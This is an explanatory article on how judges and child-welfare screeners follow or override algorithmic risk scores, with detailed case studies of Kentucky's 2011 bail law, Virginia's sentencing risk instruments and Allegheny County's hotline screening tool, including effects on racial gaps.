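# How judges and caseworkers follow or override algorithmic risk scores

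## Risk scores, recommendations and overrides

Many courts, probation services and child protection agencies give officials a statistical estimate of how risky a person or family is. The estimate is usually a risk score, a number calculated from a person's record that ranks how likely a specified outcome is, such as a new arrest or a child's removal from home. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine* that most scores used in criminal courts rest on older statistical methods and look more like a points questionnaire than machine learning. The judge or caseworker makes the decision and may follow the score, set it aside, or weigh it with everything else in the file.

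Researchers have extensively studied how well risk scores predict and whether they err more often for one group than for another. But judges decide whether defendants are released or jailed, so it also matters how often officials depart from the scores, for whom, and whether those departures widen or narrow racial gaps. The answers determine whether testing an algorithm alone is a useful guide to the decisions courts and agencies make with it.

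### Where the score enters

At a bail hearing, held soon after an arrest, the judge decides on what terms the accused person may go home until trial. In many US courts, the main choice is whether to require money. According to Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a study of bail in Kentucky, the legal aim is to set the lowest bail that will bring the person back to court and keep the public safe. A defendant who cannot pay stays in jail. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. White could not pay the $7,500 bail the judge set and spent 83 days in custody before trial.

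In the Kentucky procedure that Albright describes, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviewed the person in jail, worked out the score and telephoned a judge within 24 hours of booking. The officer described the person, the alleged incident and the risk level, and the judge decided in a few minutes. Elsewhere the judge may also hear from the victim and lawyers for both sides, read the arresting officer's report, and learn about the person's job, housing and family.

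In felony sentencing, the risk score is one part of a larger set of forms. In Virginia, a prosecutor or probation officer fills in worksheets that yield a recommended range of punishment. The judge must state in court that they have reviewed the forms, but may sentence outside the range if they give a written reason. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the risk score applies only to certain drug, fraud and larceny offenders for whom the worksheets would otherwise recommend jail or prison. Those with low scores get a recommendation for an alternative, such as supervised probation or treatment.

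Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score since 2016 to help decide whether to send an investigator after a call to its child maltreatment hotline. State law lets the county either investigate or dismiss the less urgent class of reports, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes how it handles them. A call screener records the allegation, checks the names against the county's linked databases and generates a score from 1 to 20. If the score is 18 or more and the household has a child under 16, the software shows a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of the number and defaults to an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it shows a "low-risk protocol" notice and defaults to dismissal. A supervisor can change either default. The investigator who later visits the family does not see the score.

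### From points to a decision

The word "algorithm" often covers four separate things that come between a person's record and what happens to that person. This section separates them using an invented county, where the bail court scores everyone on five questions.

| Question | Points if yes |
|---|---|
| Is the person 22 or younger? | 2 |
| Is another charge already pending? | 3 |
| Has the person missed a court date in the past two years? | 2 |
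| Does the person have an earlier conviction? | 1 |
| Has the person served a jail or prison sentence? | 2 |

Daniel is 21. He has one earlier conviction, for which he paid a fine, and he missed a court date last year. Together, these give him a risk score of five out of ten.

The five points stand for a prediction. County staff reviewed past defendants with five points and found that 25 in every 100 missed a court date or were arrested again while awaiting trial. That rate describes people with records like Daniel's, but nobody knows whether he would be among the 25.

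The county groups the score into a category, called the risk label, before the judge sees it. Here 0 to 3 points is low, 4 to 6 is moderate and 7 to 10 is high. Daniel's judge sees only the word "moderate" and so cannot distinguish him from someone with four or six points.

The recommendation is the action that a policy attaches to the score or label. This county recommends release without money bail for the low group, release without money bail but with a monthly check-in for the moderate group, and money bail for the high group. Daniel's recommendation is release with a check-in.

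The prosecutor then tells the judge that Daniel threatened a neighbour, which the checklist does not cover, and the judge sets bail at $2,000.

Suppose the county starts the high group at five points instead of seven. Daniel's record and the figure of 25 in 100 stay the same, but he is now labeled high-risk and the recommendation is money bail. Statistics alone don't determine whether the county should pick seven or five. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative, meaning that it depends on how one weighs needless detention against missed court dates and new crimes. Albright makes the same point about recommendations, since many different ones fit the same predictions. In 2011, for instance, Kentucky's legislature attached a recommendation of no money bail to the low and moderate labels without changing how officers added up the points.

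The best-known real checklist of this kind is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which estimates the risk of a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent arrest before trial. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 US jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports the PSA's users. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, and many counties and cities elsewhere have adopted it too. It uses nine factors covering age, the current charge, criminal history and past court attendance, but not race or gender.

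Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) prints the full points tables. In the score for missing court, a pending charge adds one point, any earlier conviction adds one, and a single missed court date in the past two years adds two. Someone with all three has four points, which converts to 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. The score for new arrests uses different points and a separate six-step scale. For new violent arrests, the judge gets a flag that is either present or absent.

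The PSA does not produce a recommendation itself. Local officials write a decision matrix, a table that converts one or more scores, sometimes with the charge, into a recommendation. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* describes the usual form, a grid with the missed-court score on one side, the new-arrest score on the other, and a level of supervision in each box. Many places add exceptions by charge. For example, a person with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge would score very low, so local policy may assign a higher level regardless of the score. The guide keeps detention out of the grid because federal and state law govern who is eligible for it. Not every county follows this approach. The matrix in Dane County, Wisconsin, has two possible results, cash bail or release on a signature.

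These scores seldom predict the outcome people care about. The PSA estimates arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do. The Allegheny score estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. The county's public page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes this more loosely as the likelihood that a child will experience harm. The two outcomes differ because harm can go unreported and removal is an official's decision.

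### Overrides and adherence

An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. It is upward if the decision is harsher or more intrusive, like Daniel's $2,000, and downward if it is more lenient, as when a judge releases someone for whom the policy recommends money bail. Adherence is the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation. Official reports use other terms. Virginia's commission, for example, calls adherence "concurrence", upward overrides "aggravation" and downward overrides "mitigation".

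Overriding can take very little effort. A Kentucky judge only had to give the officer a reason over the phone, and "flight risk" was enough. A Virginia judge has to give the reason in writing.

An override rate is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the county's cutoff as well as the judge's decisions. Suppose a judge sets money bail for the 40 highest-scoring of 100 defendants, whatever the county recommends. If the county recommends money bail for those 40 and release for the rest, the judge never overrides. If the county recommends money bail for only the top ten and release for the rest, the same decisions include 30 overrides, all from release to money bail.

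The override rate also depends on how many cases receive a recommendation. If a county has 100 cases and advises its judges only about the five people with the highest scores, and a judge rejects that advice twice, the override rate is 40 percent of the cases with a recommendation and 2 percent of all cases. The county could accurately report either figure. Coverage varies widely in real systems. Kentucky's recommendation reached 90 percent of cases, while the concurrence rate in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) covers only the reports that the software had marked for automatic investigation.

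Virginia's overall concurrence rate does not show whether judges follow the risk score. When the risk form recommends an alternative to prison, a judge who instead imposes a prison term within the ordinary range still counts as concurring.

Even a well-defined adherence rate measures only how often decision-makers agree with a recommendation, and they can agree without being influenced by it. *PSA Performance Outcomes* (2026), from the Pretrial Services Agency (PSA) for the District of Columbia, reports that judges' initial release orders matched the agency's recommendations in 83 percent of cases in fiscal 2025, against a target range of 68 to 72 percent. That figure is equally consistent with judges relying heavily on the agency and with the agency recommending what judges would have ordered anyway.

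### Three systems to compare

Measuring what a risk score changes requires knowing what officials do without it, so there are three systems to compare. "Human alone" means decisions that officials make without the score, usually before its introduction or in a control group. "Algorithm alone" is the hypothetical outcome if officials followed every recommendation. "Human plus algorithm" is the deployed system, in which an official sees the score and decides. Albright distinguishes two versions of this system, one in which officials get only the prediction and one in which they also get a recommendation.

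Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a score may predict reasonably well without beating judges, and may predict better than judges without improving their decisions when they use it. This is partly because judges and scores draw on different information. A judge may notice remorse or a gang tattoo that no database records, but may also be tired or put off by someone's manner. An override can therefore be more or less accurate than the score, and the number of overrides does not show which.

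D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that anyone can run an algorithm on old cases to see what it would have recommended, but a judge who has seen the score can't decide the case again without having seen it. To compare decisions made with and without the score, researchers therefore need a second group of cases. For *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gave the judge in Dane County the PSA in a randomly selected part of the hearings and withheld it in the others.

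### Gaps between groups, and outcomes nobody sees

The racial gap is the difference in how often racial groups receive a given decision. If judges set money bail for 50 of 100 Black defendants and 35 of 100 white defendants, the gap is 15 percentage points. The gap can arise because one group has higher scores, because judges treat Black and white defendants with the same score differently, or for both reasons.

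A conditional gap compares people with the same score. Suppose 20 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white defendants have five points each, and judges set money bail for 12 of those Black defendants and eight of those white defendants. The conditional gap is 60 percent minus 40 percent, or 20 percentage points. The comparison has to use the score itself, since two people who share the label "moderate" may be two points apart. A conditional gap of zero would not prove that the court is fair, because the score draws on criminal records that already reflect how police and courts have treated each group.

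The last difficulty affects every comparison with the algorithm alone. A defendant in jail cannot skip court or be arrested again, so nobody observes what would have happened after release. Researchers usually call this the selective labels problem. Suppose judges release 70 of 100 defendants and detain 30, and 14 of the 70 fail, meaning they miss court or are arrested again before trial. The algorithm would also release 70, but it would detain ten people whom the judges released and release ten whom they detained. Four of the ten it would detain failed, which leaves ten failures among the 60 people both would release. Nobody knows how many of the ten whom only the algorithm would release would have failed, so its total could be anywhere from 10 to 20. The judges' 14 falls within that range, so researchers cannot tell from the data which did better.

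McKay observes that a judge's mistake becomes visible only when a person the judge released fails to appear in court or commits a crime. If a judge detains someone who would have returned to court, no one finds out that the decision was wrong. This gives judges a reason to err on the side of detention, whether or not they use a risk score.

According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the problem is also widespread outside criminal justice. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a hotline that dismisses a report never learns what an investigator would have found. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomized trial like the one in Dane County can measure exactly how much the score changes a judge's error rate, even though the error rates with and without the score are both unknown. For the algorithm alone, the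 same trial gives only a range, which widens with the number of people the algorithm would release but the judge did not.

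## Kentucky: bail after the 2011 law that made risk scores mandatory

Kentucky judges have had some kind of pretrial risk score available since the 1970s, but officials used it inconsistently. By 2010, a decade of growth in the jail and prison population was straining the state budget. The legislature responded with House Bill 463, which took effect on June 8, 2011. Its backers hoped that risk scores would help reduce the number of people behind bars, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018) in a brief on the results for the American Constitution Society, a US legal organization.

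The 2011 law required pretrial officers and judges to discuss the defendant's risk label, which had been optional. It also introduced a recommendation to release defendants labeled low or moderate risk without money bail, and made no recommendation for those labeled high risk. A judge could override the recommendation with a few words over the phone.

### The checklist and the phone call

The tool in use was the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a list of 12 yes-or-no questions that the state's pretrial agency had developed from its own court records. These are the points that applied from March 2011, as Albright reports them:

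| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| No verified local address for the past 12 months | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a serious felony (class A, B or C) | 1 |
| Another case already pending | 7 |
| Warrant for, or record of, a missed court date in a felony or misdemeanor case | 2 |
| Missed court date in a criminal traffic case | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 2 |
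| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent conviction | 1 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

Defendants with 0 to 5 points were rated low risk, those with 6 to 13 moderate and those with 14 to 24 high. A pending case alone was enough for a moderate rating. A man with a pending case, no verified address, one missed court date and an old misdemeanor conviction would have 13 points, so he would be rated moderate and the law would recommend release without money bail. If he also had an old felony conviction, he would have 14 points and be rated high, and the law would no longer recommend it.

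Pretrial officers told the judge the risk label over the phone, but not the points. Albright listened to eight sample calls that were available on the pretrial agency's website in 2019. In these calls, the officers also gave the defendant's name and age and quoted the police report. The defendant was not on the line, and no prosecutor had reviewed the charges. Nobody stated the defendant's race, but a name and a county can suggest it, and the judges' forms listed it during the years Albright studied.

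Money bail is especially hard on defendants in Kentucky because the state bans commercial bail bonds, so those who can't pay can't hire a bondsman to put up the money. If a defendant is still in jail after 24 hours, the pretrial officer tells the court, and the judge can change the terms.

Before House Bill 463, judges granted release without money bail in 32 percent of the cases in Albright's data. The law recommended it in 90 percent, so overrides were going to be common unless judges nearly tripled their use of such releases. Albright calculates that a legislature trying to match existing practice would have recommended release only for people with fewer than four points, rather than fewer than 14.

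### A small rise in releases that did not last

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the first detailed study of the law, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson analyzed more than a million Kentucky criminal cases to see whether trends shifted when the law took effect. In the months after the law, the share of people judges released without requiring them to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept's (2020) report on the study, and the rise was larger for defendants labeled low or moderate risk.

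Releases rose much less than lenient bail decisions did, with the share of defendants released within three days going from 63 to 67 percent. This is probably because many defendants with money bail manage to pay it. If a judge drops a $500 requirement, a defendant who would have paid it goes home either way, so the change frees only those who could not have paid.

Stevenson and Doleac compare the four-point rise with what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendation. Everyone labeled low or moderate would then have gone home without paying, so the release rate in that group would have risen by 37 points, from 63 percent to 100. The actual rise was about a ninth of that. (The brief gives the 63 and 67 percent for low and moderate defendants, whereas Stevenson's article gives them for all defendants. Since nearly everyone was low or moderate, this makes little difference.)

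Judges varied widely in how often they followed the recommendation, though all worked under the same law and heard risk labels from the same checklist. The median judge granted release without money bail to 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and so overrode the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted it to more than 70 percent, and others almost never did. A statewide adherence rate is therefore a poor guide to what any one defendant could expect.

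The effect also faded, and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of the initial increase in release without bail had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Within a couple of years, the overall release rate was lower than before the reform. A return to old habits is a plausible explanation, but the release rate also depends on how much bail judges set and which charges police bring, and both can change over time for reasons unrelated to the risk score.

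Stevenson found that missed court dates and arrests before trial increased along with releases. Some increase is to be expected when fewer people are in jail, but supporters of risk scores had hoped that judges would choose more accurately whom to release, and so could release more people without an increase in missed court dates or arrests. Kentucky's results do not show that benefit. They also provide little evidence of how well the checklist would have performed if judges had followed it, because judges so often did not.

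Stevenson and Doleac attribute the overrides to judges' incentive to err on the side of detention, which they expect to be stronger for elected judges. They contrast Kentucky, where judges face elections, with New Jersey, where governors appoint them. In New Jersey, two successive governors backed reform, and the jail population fell sharply after a bail law that included risk scores. But that law did much more than introduce a score, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of electing or appointing judges. Within Kentucky, Albright found no significant difference in response to the recommendation between judges who had faced an opponent in the 2010 election and those who had not.

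### Separating the recommendation from the label

A before-and-after comparison includes the effects of everything that changed in June 2011. House Bill 463 had about 110 sections, and one required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. This could have changed who came before a judge. Within the bail process, the recommendation also took effect at the same time as the duty to discuss the risk label.

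Albright tried to measure the effect of the recommendation alone. The latest version of the study, from April 2025, uses about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 18, 2011 to June 30, 2013, when the points did not change. Albright left out the offenses that the law had moved from arrest to citation. The court data contained only the labels, so Albright worked out each defendant's points from the checklist answers. This let Albright tell a defendant with 13 points from one with 12, which the judge could not do.

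**Difference-in-differences.** Albright first compared two changes over time. People labeled low or moderate received a new recommendation in June 2011, and people labeled high did not. The change in the high group therefore serves as an estimate of what would have happened to everyone without the recommendation. Subtracting it from the change in the low and moderate group leaves the effect of the law on that group:

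effect = (low and moderate after − low and moderate before) − (high after − high before)

Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share who received bail without money started at 31 percent and rose about 15 points more than it did among high-risk defendants. That is an increase of about half, but roughly half of low- and moderate-risk defendants still received money bail against the recommendation.

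The method assumes that the two groups were on parallel paths before the law. Albright found that they were, but could check only the few months between the March change in the risk-score points and June. Judges became more lenient at every score from 0 to 13. The rate of lenient decisions rose by 14.8 percentage points from 60 percent for people with a score of 0, and by 10.1 percentage points from 18 percent for people with a score of 13.

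The next comparison, a difference-in-discontinuities, focuses on people close to the boundary. Someone with 13 points and someone with 14 have nearly the same predicted risk, but after the law only the person with 13 was recommended for release without money bail. Judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to grant it to people just below the boundary than to people just above it.

The recommendation accounts for only part of that jump. The risk label also changes from moderate to high at 14 points, and people just above the boundary are more likely to have a felony conviction, about 60 percent against 40 percent. Both differences existed before the law, when there was no recommendation, and Albright found a jump of 6.5 percentage points at the same boundary in that period. Subtracting that from the later jump leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40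 percent over the 16 percent of people with 14 points who got bail without money.

The risk label was optional before the law. If some judges had never heard it, part of the 6.2 points could come from their hearing "moderate" or "high" for the first time, rather than from the recommendation.

Albright estimated how often judges used the labels before the law from the other boundary, between scores of 5 and 6. The label changes there from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same, so any jump comes from the label. The jump was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If the label's effect on judges who heard it stayed constant, judges used it in about 80 percent of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

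In the remaining 20 percent, the label was new, so the recommendation's effect is 6.2 points minus 20 percent of the label's effect at the 14-point boundary. Albright could not observe the label's effect, but the earlier 6.5-point jump limits it to between 0 and 8.1 points. The recommendation's effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a 30 to 40 percent increase in lenient decisions for people near the boundary.

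This range covers only the uncertainty about the label's effect. It excludes sampling error, which is considerable because the period before the law is so short. The calculation also assumes that judges used labels equally often at both boundaries. A separate check avoids that assumption by looking at people who had no points and faced only a misdemeanor charge. Judges learned nothing new from the label in these cases, yet bail without money still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

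Albright revised the boundary estimates between versions, and the same figure of 6.2 points means different things in each:

| Effect on bail without money, in percentage points | March 2024 version | April 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Jump at the 14-point boundary after the law | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| Jump at the same boundary before the law | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Recommendation's effect before adjustment | 7.6 | 6.2 |
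| Recommendation's effect after adjustment | 6.2 | 4.6 to 6.2 |

The later version's estimate is smaller, but both versions support the conclusion that the recommendation changed decisions independently of the prediction behind it. This fits with Stevenson's more pessimistic account because the two studies measured different outcomes. Stevenson found that the reform barely reduced the jail population, while Albright found that judges' bail terms responded to the recommendation, though much less than the legislature wanted. Albright's data also end in mid-2013, before most of the fading that Stevenson found.

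### Why a recommendation might change a judge's mind

Most Kentucky judges already knew the risk labels, so the recommendation should have had almost no effect if it only passed on information. Albright argues that it makes a visible mistake less damaging for the judge. If someone released without money bail commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the legislature.

Albright sets this out as a comparison of costs to the judge's reputation. If the judge sets money bail, there is a probability p_D that the defendant stays in jail, and detaining someone costs the judge c_D. If the judge sets no money bail, there is a probability p_M that the defendant misses court or is arrested again, and that costs the judge c_M. The model assumes that a judge who set money bail pays nothing if the defendant posts it and then offends, because the judge was visibly strict. The judge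 chooses money bail when it is the cheaper option:

p_D × c_D < p_M × c_M

In an example with invented numbers, a judge loses 1 unit of reputation when a defendant is detained and 5 units when a defendant fails after a lenient decision. Money bail leads to detention half the time, so its expected loss is 0.5 units. The judge therefore sets money bail for anyone whose chance of failing is above 10 percent. If the legislature recommends leniency, it shares the blame for a failure and the judge loses only 2.5 units, so the cutoff rises to 20 percent. A defendant with a 15 percent chance of failing no longer receives money bail, even though the judge's estimate of the risk is the same.

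The model predicts more lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants and no change for high-risk defendants, and the data match. Albright also gives some anecdotal support, citing judges in New York City who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

But the evidence against the information-only account is stronger than the evidence for the liability explanation. Judges who felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes, or who disliked having to give a reason for an override, would produce the same numbers. Albright has no data on how much blame judges expected or received. Liability also doesn't easily explain why so many judges refused protection from blame, unless they believed voters would blame them anyway.

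### How the racial gap widened

Stevenson found that the gap between Black and white defendants in release without money bail grew from about 2 percentage points before the law to 10 afterward. The March 2024 version of Albright's study examines why. All of Albright's figures by race here come from that version because the April 2025 version reports none.

About 84 percent of the defendants in the data were white and 16 percent were Black. Black defendants had higher average scores, 6.4 points against 5.3, mainly because a larger share of them had missed court or had felony or violent convictions. A larger share of Black defendants therefore fell in the high group, which received no recommendation. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive bail without money.

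Before the law, 31.2 percent of white defendants and 29.8 percent of Black defendants received bail without money, a gap of 1.4 points. After the law, the gap was 9.3 points. It would have been 3.3 points if judges had always followed the algorithm, and their overrides account for the other 6. The gap was therefore wider with judges and the algorithm together than with either alone.

The difference-in-differences method leads to the same conclusion. The recommendation raised the rate of bail without money by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 percentage points for Black defendants. After the law, white defendants with scores below 14 were consistently more likely to get bail without money than Black defendants with the same score. There was no such consistent gap before the law, or after it among defendants with scores of 14 or more.

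Most of the gap appears to have arisen because Black and white defendants often face different judges, rather than because individual judges followed the recommendation for white defendants and overrode it for Black defendants. Judges generally work in one place, and fewer than 5 percent of defendants are Black in more than half of Kentucky's counties, while more than 30 percent are in a handful. The judges whose caseloads were mostly white followed the recommendation more often.

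An invented example shows how this produces a gap. Judge Allen sees 90 white defendants and 10 Black defendants, and Judge Baker sees 10 white and 40 Black. All the defendants have the same score, and neither judge treats them differently by race before or after the law. Before the law, both judges release 30 percent of defendants without money bail, so there is no gap. After the law, Allen releases 50 percent this way and Baker still releases 30 percent. Across both courts, 48 of the 100 white defendants (48 percent) and 17 of the 50 Black defendants (34 percent) are now released without money bail, a gap of 14 points.

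Albright tested this by letting each judge respond differently to the law, then measuring the remaining difference between Black and white defendants who appeared before the same judge. The extra benefit to white defendants fell from 8.0 points to 1.7, which is not statistically different from zero. Letting each county respond differently gave a similar result. Among the 114 judges with enough cases to compare, a judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher responded to the recommendation by about 4 points less.

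This is why Stevenson could report that risk assessment had no effect on racial disparities in detention once the analysis accounted for regional trends. The statewide gap widened because courts in different places responded differently. The gap still harmed Black defendants, who were less likely to benefit from the law than white defendants with the same scores, largely because of which judges decided their bail.

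Nobody has established why judges with more Black defendants responded less. Albright suggests that they may have expected the recommendation to give them less political protection in more racially mixed places. Albright also controlled for each judge's race, sex and experience, and for local elections, crime rates and population, but none of these explained the pattern by itself. In an analysis of only 94 judges, however, the link between judges' responses and their share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once Albright controlled for whether the county was rural. Kentucky's Black defendants are concentrated in a few counties, so it's hard to separate the effect of race from whatever else distinguishes those places.

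### Did judges read "moderate" differently by race?

Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports a 2019 study in which judges were more likely to ignore the release recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for white ones. It names Stevenson as the study's author and quotes her as saying that judges treated the moderate label as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. This description fits Albright's 2019 paper on the same law, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, but not Stevenson's 2018 article.

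Albright's 2024 results only weakly support the claim that judges read the word "moderate" differently depending on a defendant's race. If they did, there should be a clear gap between Black and white defendants who have that label and the same judge. The remaining difference of 1.7 points is small, and it covers low and moderate defendants together. The statewide gap also appeared at both low and moderate scores, which a problem with the "moderate" label alone would not explain.

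However, the 1.7-point estimate is imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from about 9 points against Black defendants to about 5 points in their favor. Some judges may well have interpreted the label differently by race, but the 2024 version does not show that they did, and it suggests that this was not the main source of the gap.

### The tool since 2013

Kentucky replaced this checklist with the PSA in July 2013. Unlike the checklist, the PSA counts age and leaves out a person's address, means of support and history of drug and alcohol abuse. Judges can still override it, and in 2020 Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, told The Intercept that judges were "overriding the findings of the risk assessment tool."

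Albright's estimates cover the first two years after the law, when Kentucky used a checklist with 12 questions and three risk labels. Kentucky has since changed tools, which limits how far the estimates apply today. The reasons judges gave for departing from the recommendation, and the uneven spread of Black defendants among the state's courts, did not depend on how the old checklist assigned points.

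## Virginia: risk scores in felony sentencing

Virginia judges receive a risk score after a conviction, when they must decide how much punishment the person deserves as well as consider the risk they pose. In Kentucky, judges hear a risk label before trial, when the main concern is whether a defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble. A Virginia judge who departs from the score may doubt the prediction, or may accept it but think something else matters more.

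Virginia turned to risk scores to save prison space. In 1994 the legislature abolished parole, required people to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences, and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. *Assessing Risk*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, describes the fear that these changes would cause a fiscal "collapse" of the prison system. The legislature set a goal of diverting 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and the new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission set out to identify them with a risk score.

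### One instrument for leniency and one for severity

The commission tried a first version of the nonviolent instrument in six judicial circuits and launched a revised one statewide on July 1, 2002. It covers only drug, larceny and fraud cases and excludes anyone with a violent conviction. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, explain that the commission built it from the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders to predict a new felony conviction within three years of return to the community. The points depended on the offense, criminal record, age, gender, employment and marital status. Being under 30 added 13 points, four more than having five or more earlier adult incarcerations.

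The commission set the cutoff so that a quarter of defendants scored below it, then raised it by three points in 2004. Defendants below the cutoff get a recommendation for diversion. If the guidelines call for prison, meaning more than 12 months, diversion is probation or a shorter jail term. If they call for jail, diversion is probation or another sentence without custody. A revision in 2013 removed employment and marital status from the score.

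The sex offender instrument, which started a year earlier, covers rape and sexual assault and permits longer sentences. The commission built it from 579 cases to predict a new arrest for a sex offense or another crime against a person within five years. Scores above its three cutoffs raise the top of the recommended range by 50, 100 and 300 percent. If the range normally ended at ten years, a score above the highest cutoff would let the judge impose 40 years and still comply with the guidelines.

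The judge receives the worksheets with a cover sheet that shows the recommended range. The nonviolent form has a checkbox marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" just below the range. The sex offender form has three boxes there, one for each increase. A judge who wants the exact score has to look through the pages behind the cover sheet. Neither form gives a probability of reoffending, so the judge learns only how a defendant ranks against others.

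Judges can disregard the risk assessments. The Virginia General Assembly appoints judges for eight-year terms, and since 2009 it has considered their compliance with the guidelines when deciding whether to reappoint them. But an ordinary prison term counts as compliant whatever the nonviolent score, so this review gives judges no reason to follow the score.

Prosecutors also influence the result, so an override attributed to a judge may be partly a prosecutor's decision. About 12 percent of felony convictions came from trials, and the rest came from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the two sides had already agreed on. The score is available during these negotiations. Officials filled in the risk form for only about 70 percent of the nonviolent defendants who appeared eligible, and commission staff said officials were less likely to complete it when a plea agreement fixed the sentence.

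### Sentences moved, but the total did not

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) used the commission's records of felony sentences to compare cases in two ways. The final version appeared in an economics journal, and many of the detailed figures are in its *Online Appendix* (2023).

Stevenson and Doleac first compared defendants just above and just below a cutoff, as Albright did at the 14-point boundary in Kentucky. Nonviolent defendants just above the cutoff received sentences about 1.75 months longer, in a group whose average sentence was 10.7 months. In the working paper, they were also 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison. For sex offenders, Stevenson and Doleac found that scoring just above the lowest of the three cutoffs raised the chance of incarceration by 6 percentage points and the length of the sentence by about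 34 percent.

The effects extended beyond people near the cutoff. The working paper estimates that after 2002, sentences rose by about 10 percent for the fifth of nonviolent defendants with the highest predicted risk and fell by about 7 percent for the fifth with the lowest.

Judges often overrode the recommendations. They diverted 44 percent of the defendants recommended for diversion and 16 percent of those who were not. About 34 percent of defendants with a score were recommended for diversion, so around two in five diversions went to defendants who had not been recommended for it.

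The second comparison, a difference-in-differences, measured the effect of the whole policy. Stevenson and Doleac used about 64,700 felony cases from fiscal years 2001 to 2004, two years on each side of the launch. They compared the change in sentences for defendants eligible for the nonviolent instrument with the change for everyone else. The chance of incarceration for eligible defendants rose by 1 percentage point, from 79 percent, and their sentences grew by about 4 percent. Neither change was statistically significant.

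This result is disappointing for an instrument that can only recommend leniency. If low scorers got shorter sentences and the average stayed the same, other defendants must have received longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges responded when the instrument did not recommend leniency as well as when it did. The legislature wanted it to identify defendants who should be spared, but judges seem to have also taken the lack of a recommendation as a reason not to spare someone.

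After Virginia launched the sex offender instrument, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24 percent, although the policy only authorized increases. *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) reports that sentences for sexual assault did go up. For those cases, the policy also raised the bottom of the recommended range, which made it harder for judges to be lenient.

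Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protects the judge from blame in rape cases, much as Albright argues that Kentucky's recommendation does. Several Virginia judges told them so, but as in Kentucky, nobody measured how much blame the judges expected. The main alternative explanation is that the scores taught judges that rape defendants were less dangerous than they had thought, but this is hard to believe because the form gives no probabilities.

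### No fall in reoffending, and fading use

Stevenson and Doleac found no reduction in crime from moving custody from low scorers to high scorers. In theory, this shift should reduce crime even if total custody stays the same, because the people most likely to reoffend spend more time locked up. The share of eligible defendants with a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 percentage points, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.3 points. They also tried other time windows and counted new charges instead of convictions. Of the 18 estimates in the appendix, only two are statistically significant, and both are increases.

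One reason may be that the score predicts only weakly. In a random pair of one person who went on to reoffend and one who did not, the first has the higher score about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine learning model with many more inputs, including race, and it reached only 59 percent. They note that scores often look more accurate elsewhere partly because they cover a wider mix of people, and that people who have all committed similar low-level offenses are harder to rank.

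Judges also came to rely on the score less. In the working paper, the jump in sentence length at the nonviolent cutoff was largest in fiscal years 2003 and 2004, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of defendants recommended for diversion who received it fell from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the effects of novelty and training wore off or that judges tried the score and did not find it useful, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

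### Youth raises the score and lowers the sentence

Young people reoffend more often than older people, so almost every risk score rates them as higher risk. Courts, however, have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are more impulsive and easily led, and many grow out of crime. A 20-year-old in Virginia gets 13 extra points for an age that a judge may regard as the best argument for probation.

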